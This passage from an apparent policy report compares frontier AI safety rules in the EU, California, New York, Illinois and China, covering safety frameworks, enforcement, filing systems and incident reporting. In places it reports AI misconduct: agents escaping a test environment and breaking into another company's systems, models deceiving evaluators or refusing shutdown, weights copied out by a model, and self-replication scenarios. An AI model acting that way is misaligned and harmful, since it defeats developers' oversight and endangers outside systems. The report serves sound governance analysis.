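The main objection to this process is that developers define their own acceptable risk. In the cyber example, the provider drew the Tier 2 line at 10 networks and set its margin at 6. A rival could draw the line at 15 and set its margin at 12. If its model also scored 7, the rival would follow the same steps but place the model in Tier 1 and sell it with light safeguards. The Code gives no figure for the line or the margin, and a developer competing for customers has a reason to set both high.

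Some developers' frameworks also contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer go ahead with a risky model if competitors have already released comparably unsafe ones, on the grounds that one more adds little to the danger. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful firm sets the standard for all of them.

The AI Office discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026 at a meeting of the signatory taskforce, which it chairs. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office emphasised that developers should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade press article, adds that the AI Office wants strict conditions on evidence and procedure but has not settled how to judge whether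 a competitor's model is less safe.

Defenders of the Code can reply that a provider must justify its choices to a regulator that can challenge them. The provider must explain in its framework why its criteria keep risk acceptable, and apply that reasoning to the particular model in its model report. The Code defines an "appropriate" measure as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a margin chosen only to suit the launch schedule would not qualify. The Commission could ask the rival why a model that can take over 11 of 20 company networks needs only basic monitoring. If the answer is poor, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and require further mitigation. Christoph points out that the Commission can also open a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.

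There is also a practical case for letting developers set the figures, at least for now, because tests of dangerous capabilities change quickly. A score that indicated danger on a 2025 test may mean little on a newer one. The Code allows "moderate" as a risk estimate, which suggests that the science can't yet support a common numerical limit.

The Commission's power to challenge a developer's reasoning is a good remedy for careless or inconsistent arguments, but a weaker one against a developer that argues carefully for a high tolerance of risk, because the Code sets no common limit on risk. The power also depends on having enough skilled officials to find the flaws in a long technical report. Christoph, writing before enforcement began, described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*,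 the experts who drafted the chapter had asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

### What signatories have produced, and whether the Code will change

There is little public evidence about the quality of signatories' work, partly because their model reports go to the AI Office, which must keep trade secrets and other information in them confidential. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

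More firms are at least writing frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). This shows that OpenAI is paying attention to the Code, but a company's description of its own compliance is weak evidence of the quality of that work.

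GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, found in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and that their evaluations are hard to compare because the methods, baselines and formats differ. This weakens the reply to the main objection, since an official who can't compare two firms' results will struggle to show that one of them tolerates too much risk.

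GovAI also found that evaluations have focused on the version of a model that ordinary customers use, and have covered programmes that give trusted users special access less consistently. A similar gap in cyber testing would matter for the imagined provider, because its vetted customers receive the most dangerous version of the model. If a criminal stole one of those customers' passwords, the figure of 4 in 100 would not indicate the risk, because it comes from tests of the ordinary version.

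The experts who drafted the chapter expected it to need regular revision. In their July 2025 statement, they asked the European Commission to review it at fixed intervals, such as every two years, and to allow emergency updates in very rare cases. The Commission still presents the text of 10 July 2025 as the current Code. A two-year cycle would bring the first review in mid-2027.

In the meantime, the Commission has been explaining the existing text in more detail. Besides the October report on responsibilities, it has published *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside testers. At the July 2026 taskforce meeting, the AI Office also explained how data on how people use a model after release can inform the provider's risk assessment. Such guidance is quicker to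 produce than a new Code, and the signatories have agreed to read the chapter in line with it.

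## American state laws that make developers publish and follow their own safety plans

California's SB 53, like the EU's Code, has developers write their own safety plans, but it relies more on public disclosure than on supervision. Signatories to the Code report mainly to the AI Office, whereas a large frontier developer in California has to publish its plan on its website. No state official has to approve the plan, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it.

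### What SB 53 requires

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a safety framework. In it, the developer must describe how it approaches ten topics:

- building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
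- applying mitigations based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
- updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new public report
- protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
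- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. It doesn't say how capable a model must be to cross a threshold, or how much outside testing is enough. A developer could probably cover the topic of third parties by writing that it uses outside testers when it considers them useful. The EU's Code, by comparison, normally requires outside evaluation.

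The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. Smaller frontier developers publish a much less detailed report, with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Either report can be part of a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

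SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. For large frontier developers, the ban extends to statements about following their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk from its models or doesn't publish its transparency report faces no penalty under SB 53 itself.

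A developer can redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require it to send that version to anyone, so an official who doubts a redaction would presumably have to demand the text in an investigation.

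### Why California chose this approach

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Governor Newsom vetoed it because he found it too burdensome for developers, as Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* explains. He then convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 made recommendations on transparency, safety practices and reporting harmful events.

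Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 partly on that report. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

This approach let legislators avoid deciding how safe a model has to be, a question on which there was little settled science. The major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, so they could hardly object that writing one was impossible. The legislators wrote in the law's findings that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care, so they didn't present transparency as sufficient.

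Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York and Illinois have since copied most of it.

### What New York and Illinois changed

All three states require a framework on the same ten topics, and all three let the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. The main differences are:

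| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the developer must describe | How it "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
| Registration | None | With DIGIT, renewed at least every two years | With the state's emergency management agency, renewed at least yearly |
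| Additional check on frameworks | None | DIGIT can add reporting and publication rules | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The words "in detail" in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) could matter in court. One vague sentence about outside testing might satisfy California's law but would be hard to defend in New York as a detailed description.

New York's original act went further. It required developers to state their commitments specifically enough for someone to readily determine whether they had followed them, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The 2026 amendment, prompted by Governor Hochul's complaint that the bill wasn't specific enough, removed that clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* nevertheless describes the act's core transparency requirements as largely intact.

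New York also requires registration. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who has owned 5% or more of it in the past five years, while a publicly traded company need only list owners of 50% or more. DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

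The disclosure statement identifies who is responsible for a model but doesn't cover how safe the model is, so DIGIT will have to read the frameworks to judge that. The act doesn't require developers to submit them, although DIGIT can require it by rule. According to The Paypers, a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that DIGIT hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, only in September 2026.

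The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to register from 1 January 2027 but doesn't require a framework until a year later. The transparency reports aren't delayed, so during 2027 developers must summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. In practice, they can use the one they wrote for California. The Act also calls for these summaries to be machine-readable, which should make it easier for outsiders to compare developers' claims.

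### How much developers promise

These laws can only be as strong as the promises developers make. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the written safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published the study in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so the scores cover promises made before the law could penalise companies for breaking them.

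Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if, for each criterion, it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: mitigations and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
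| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

Some of the weakest areas are basic. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks nobody has identified yet. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

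The benchmark behind the low scores comes from industries with decades of practice, and Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had helped to devise the benchmark. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored whether a commitment appears in a framework, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, so a careful company that writes little down would do badly.

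But enforcement of SB 53 depends on the written text, because the attorney general can penalise a company only for breaking commitments it made. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that promised only to consider a pause as appropriate would probably not break that commitment by never pausing.

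A company could also score badly in the study and still comply with SB 53. The law doesn't require a developer to state the maximum risk it will accept, search for unknown risks or appoint a risk officer. The EU's Code covers all three in some form, so a signatory may have to promise more under the Code than under SB 53.

### What would prove a breach

A dispute over OpenAI shows how hard it can be to prove that a company broke even a fairly definite commitment. In its safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to putting safeguards in place before it releases a model that it rates "high" risk in an area such as cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as high risk in cybersecurity.

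The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that this was a misreading, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

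To win a penalty for breach of the framework, the attorney general would have to establish three things.

1. **The model had the rating that triggers the commitment.** This looks easy, because the system card from OpenAI says the company was treating the model as high in cybersecurity. But it also says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. OpenAI could argue that a cautious rating doesn't trigger every duty, although the system card says that the rating activated the associated safeguards.
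2. **The commitment required these safeguards for that rating.** A court would need the version of the framework that applied on the day of release. Drafts, internal messages and OpenAI's treatment of earlier models could show how the company itself understood the wording.
3. **The safeguards were missing at release.** The best evidence would be the model's deployment settings, monitoring logs and the record of the release decision. These are all inside the company, and the public transparency report only has to summarise the steps it took.

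The second point matters most, and good records can't settle it if the text supports both readings. The law's good-faith exception might not help OpenAI. It protects reasonable but mistaken statements, such as a claim to have followed the framework, but the separate penalty for breaking a framework has no such exception. OpenAI would therefore have to persuade the court that its reading was correct, not just reasonable.

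A commitment with a number in it is much easier to enforce. The imagined provider in the previous section promised extra safeguards for any model that could take over 6 of 20 simulated company networks. A test log showing a score of 7, together with proof that the provider released the model with only light safeguards, would establish a breach.

OpenAI's safeguards were questioned again in July 2026, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards it had promised for large-scale internal use.

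In November, California sued OpenAI over the July incident. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's general unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. The attorney general calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, while OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A deception claim lets the state compare all of OpenAI's public statements with its conduct, so the case need not depend on the meaning of one ambiguous clause.

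### Whether publication makes up for vague promises

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that publishing a weak plan does a company some harm. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report. Stelling and colleagues argue that public scores can push companies to improve, particularly where reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. They also point out that when one company makes a commitment, its rivals find it harder to call it impractical. The peer ceiling of 54% supports this, since every practice counted in it was already in some company's framework.

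Publication also lets outsiders compare a new version of a framework with the old one. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders struggled to tell sensible revisions from weakened commitments. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

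This rule has gaps. The developer makes the first judgement about whether a change is material, and its justification doesn't have to satisfy anyone. Because the deadline runs from the change, a developer could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the looser threshold on 5 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. The law doesn't specify which version binds the developer until then, although the attorney general could argue that the older, published version does.

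OpenAI's clarification in February 2026 raises a similar problem, because the safety report may have either explained what the Preparedness Framework already meant or narrowed the commitment. Narrowing it would arguably be a material change, requiring OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification.

The more serious weakness is that the law encourages vague plans. It penalises a company for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one, so a cautious company lawyer has a reason to replace numbers with phrases such as "as appropriate". Bad publicity discourages this, but probably not enough when a company's rivals are just as vague. Illinois's auditors won't solve the problem either, because they will check whether a developer has complied with the law, and a developer can do that with a weak plan.

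New York is in the best position to correct the incentive because DIGIT could use its rule-making power to define what describing a threshold "in detail" means. For example, it could require developers to specify a test, a score and the action that follows. Such a rule would restore much of what the 2026 amendment removed, though developers might challenge it as going beyond the act.

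## China's security standards, filing system and rules on AI agents

China requires a company to complete a government filing before it offers a chatbot to the public, whereas a developer can release a model in the EU or California before any official has approved its safety documents. But the filing mostly concerns the chatbot's answers to users, and most of what China has written about severe AI risks is still guidance.

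### The path to a public launch

Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires a security assessment and a filing for any generative AI service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a company goes through four steps:

1. It tests its training data, model and safeguards against the national standard on basic security requirements, GB/T 45654-2025.
2. It submits the results and supporting documents through the local office of the CAC.
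3. Officials review the material. They can ask for changes, delay the filing or refuse it.
4. The CAC adds the service to its public list, and the company displays the model's name and filing number in the service or on its product page.

The company can do the first step itself or pay an outside firm. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a "dual filing", one for the service and one for the algorithm behind it. In these filings, the company must disclose its risk management, data protection, human oversight, accuracy tests and content moderation. The guide says the CAC tends to be cautious in its reviews.

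The filing procedure works more like a licence than the notification its Chinese name, *bei'an*, suggests. A company has to wait for the CAC and risks losing the service if it launches without a filing. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time there from four months to two by giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press, 2026), but even two months matters to a developer that releases several models a year.

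In 2023, companies across China's AI industry also delayed their chatbots for months while they waited for the CAC to finish its rules, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Several major products came out soon after the rules took effect that August.

The operator of an app that directly uses a model already on file only has to register with the local office. For example, a company that builds a homework helper on another firm's filed chatbot model could simply register it. If the company retrained the model first, registration would probably not be enough, because the app would no longer be using the filed model directly.

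The register is growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had been filed by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, with another 955 apps registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) notice on completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted 497 services in those ten months, more than in all of 2025.

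These totals count services, not models or AI companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. They also leave out refusals, so outsiders can't tell from them how often the CAC turns a company down.

The notice records a change to the filed details of only one service in September and October, although more than 1,100 were already on file. Developers update their models far more often than that, so most updates probably don't lead to a new entry. The EU's Code, by contrast, normally calls for an updated report every six months.

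### What the standard measures

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, prepared GB/T 45654-2025, which is formally only recommended but turns the general aims of the 2023 measures into testable criteria for companies. It covers 31 categories of risk in five areas: content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026).

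Its best-known requirements are numerical. At least 96% of the training data in a sample must reportedly be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse. TC260's February 2024 technical document, on which the standard builds, explains how to test for this:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
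| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The third test stops a company from passing the second with a model that refuses everything. The test's question bank must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the model must give acceptable answers on sensitive subjects as well as avoid forbidden ones.

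With these samples, a company could pass even if 160 of the 4,000 items were unacceptable and its model answered 15 of the 300 prohibited questions. A model that refuses only 93% of prohibited questions overall would still pass a 300-question test by chance about one time in ten. A company could keep drawing new samples until it could report a pass for a model that doesn't meet the standard, unless officials repeated the test.

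The system is well suited to controlling content. The 2023 measures require services to uphold "core socialist values", and a company has to show before launch that its model does so. Most companies are likely to take this seriously because they can't launch without the CAC's acceptance.

According to the introduction to CSET's translation, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, the final standard has much more than an earlier draft on preventing the unauthorised use of personal information and copyrighted works as training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

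### What the filing leaves out

None of the standard's five areas covers how much a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

The imagined model from the earlier sections could take over 7 of 20 simulated company networks. The EU's Code required its provider to measure its capabilities after retraining it to stop refusing requests. The Chinese standard instead requires a company to show that the model refuses prohibited questions, so the model could easily pass without its hacking ability appearing in the results.

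A 95% refusal rate is also too low for the most dangerous requests. If a model just meets the requirement and each refusal is independent, the chance that it answers at least one of ten prohibited questions is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

That may be tolerable for insults or political rumours, but it would not be for instructions on making a pathogen, because a single good answer could be enough for someone to make it.

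Refusals offer even less protection when a developer publishes a model's weights, as many leading Chinese developers do, because the filed service's test results don't apply to copies that other people have retrained.

China's filing system doesn't cover models used only inside a company. An early draft of the 2023 rules was broader, but the final version applied content controls only to output that the general public could reach, according to a repost of The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. This exemption makes sense for controlling information, since an internal model can't mislead the public directly, but less sense for preventing loss of control. A developer could let a powerful agent write code and run experiments on its own servers for months without filing anything. California's SB 53 at least requires large developers to describe how they manage that risk.

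### The turn towards severe risks

Since 2024, Chinese authorities have written much more about dangers of this kind. The documents differ widely in legal force:

| Document | Date | What it adds on severe risks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | A scenario in which AI copies itself and seeks power | Voluntary |
| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | A principle of preventing loss of control | Voluntary |
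| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | A call for stronger risk monitoring and safety oversight | Statute, but with no specific tasks for developers |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" as a security risk | Government policy that later rules and standards must fill in |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Risks from agents and robots | Voluntary |
| Agent safety standard | Still being drafted in September 2026 | Not yet settled | Mandatory once adopted |

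TC260 led the work on all three frameworks under the CAC's guidance. The first version, from 2024, said that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that such a system might first suddenly become much more intelligent, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another version of the Reuters report. A commentary on the CAC's website said the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

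The 2025 version is weaker on remedies. It warns that open-source models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers this acknowledgement significant but the countermeasure unsatisfying, because the framework only recommends better assessment of how security flaws spread from these models. That would do little to stop criminals from retraining a model that has no flaw.

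The first draft of the Cybersecurity Law amendment, in September 2025, had nothing on AI, and Article 20 was added only after lawmakers and the public suggested it, according to Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025). Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes the article as mainly a policy signal, while a lawyer cited by Caixin sees it as a legal foundation for later AI safety rules. Both can be right, since a general clause can support detailed rules that nobody has written yet.

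### Rules for AI agents

China's work on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, is more concrete. This is partly because OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. As Zhang and colleagues recount, China's national cyber emergency centre warned that OpenClaw could delete emails or important business data by misinterpreting a user's instructions. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. A national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities linked to it in two weeks of April, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*.

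On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. Under the policy, developers should become better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the right to make the final decision. Reuters describes these provisions as requirements, while Xinhua calls the document guidelines. Xinhua's description seems closer to the document's legal force, because the policy leaves much of the detail to standards and procedures that the authorities have yet to produce.

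The policy divides agents by the sector that uses them. It provides for mandatory standards, filing and product recalls in high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety. Low-risk sectors will regulate themselves (City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*). This division resembles the EU's rules for high-risk systems more than its rules for systemic risk. An agent that helps an online shop write software might fall in a low-risk sector even if it could also attack a power grid.

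The policy also sets a target of 70% adoption of agents across major industries by 2027. The government therefore has a strong interest in making agents dependable, but also a reason to avoid rules that would slow their spread.

"Operational loss of control" probably has more to do with agents like OpenClaw than with the similar-sounding scenario in the governance frameworks. TC260's 90-page report on agent safety supports this reading. It concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help against a more capable agent that tried to escape control.

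Framework 3.0, which TC260 published on 14 September 2026, covers an agent's whole life cycle. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis, compares its appendix on agents to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its riskiest actions, and the operator withdraws its credentials when taking it out of service. China had already issued the GB/Z 185-2026 series of standards on agent identity and access, but these, like the framework, are only guidance.

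The new framework discusses models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down, and it sorts risks into five levels. It also lists other countries' export controls and threats to ideological security as AI risks. Because the list is so broad, a company or regulator that works through all of it may put most of its effort into political risks, for which it already has rules, tests and staff.

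In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on the framework, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre says China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails in models. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says companies can treat the framework as advice for now, although regulators may use it as a benchmark.

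The planned agent safety standard would be different because companies would have to follow it. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the world's first mandatory national standard of its kind. A standard on permissions, logs and emergency stops would make agents safer to use, but it would not necessarily require developers to find out what their most capable models could do before releasing them.

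### The missing general law

China has no general AI law that could fill these gaps. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans but replaced it in the 2025 plan with a vaguer commitment to legislate for AI's "healthy development". According to Caixin, the general law has stalled and China is moving towards adding AI clauses to existing laws.

In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, though such research can go on for years without producing a law. Scholars have also written their own proposals, which have no official status. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a proposal by Zhang and Yang, sets out when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse.

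### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese law doesn't require developers to publish safety frameworks, so their disclosures depend on voluntary promises. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. The signatories promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. The 2025 text also calls for stronger assessment of misuse in "frontier fields", which may include weapons and cyberattacks.

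Zhang and colleagues report that only three of the 13 Chinese developers in a Concordia AI survey had published results from risk evaluations. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 01.AI, had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so. Western companies also broke this promise, but less often, as five of the 17 other signatories had not published a framework.

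*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, by one of Zhang's co-authors, goes further and says that Chinese companies neither test new frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deploying them nor follow published safety policies. The claim about testing is hard to verify from outside, because companies may keep their tests secret. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence without releasing the results. The CAC may not know which companies run such tests either, because the filing standard doesn't call for them.

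In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that Chinese developers can use as a template, though they are not required to adopt it. It sets "yellow lines", which call for extra safeguards, and "red lines", which can stop further development or release. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, much like the safety frameworks of American companies.

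Outside testing fills some of the gap. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, published an evaluation of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, according to Zhang and colleagues. CAICT rated two as high risk, partly because of how often they could help amateurs produce complete attack code. Concordia AI also monitors frontier models and describes its results in *AI Safety in China* (2026). In May 2026, the group found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

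At least one Chinese developer has changed its release plans because of a severe risk. In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) ranks close to American models in cyber ability. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs. This resembles the staged access that Anthropic used for Mythos, but the delay limits access only until the weights are published. Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people modify them after that.

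### Whether a binding regime is forming

Observers disagree about where China's AI regulation is heading, but some see a serious regime taking shape. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks China now takes AI risks more seriously. In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China points to tighter regulation and a willingness to slow model releases.

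TC260's voluntary documents can also gain force over time. It published a technical document on generative AI in 2024 and turned it into a national standard in 2025. Companies now test their services against that standard in order to file. TC260's governance frameworks could gain force in the same way, and the drafting of a mandatory standard for agents suggests that this has started. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems.

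Sceptics see these measures as mostly guidance and political control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued in 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules and was keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates. In April 2026, the CAC and four other departments did issue binding rules, but these cover humanlike companion services rather than dangerous capabilities. The Asia Society, which Zhang and colleagues cite, considers control of information the government's main concern. AI Safety in China notes that even CAICT, in a report on AI risks, gave loss of control only "medium-low" priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

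The sceptics describe the law more accurately as of December 2026. No Chinese rule in force appears to make developers test for dangerous capabilities or set limits on them, and Zhang and colleagues recommend both as reforms. But the sceptics may underestimate how quickly this could change. China already requires companies to complete a filing before a public launch, and it has a standard with numerical pass marks. If TC260 added tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons to that standard, the CAC could apply them to every new public service without waiting for a general AI law. The tests would still not cover models used only inside a company.

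## Incident reports, continuing monitoring and whistleblowers

A model report in the EU or a filing in China describes a model around the time it launches. After that, users find new ways to misuse the model and the developer connects it to new tools. Regulators learn of the resulting dangers mainly from incident reports, periodic updates and whistleblowers.

### What developers have to report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents". Article 3(49) defines these by their results. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

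- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where someone steals a model's weights or the model copies them out itself.

California uses the term "critical safety incident". According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it covers four events:

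- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

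The New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) has the same list, and so does Illinois's act. The deadlines differ much more than the American definitions do:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
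| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
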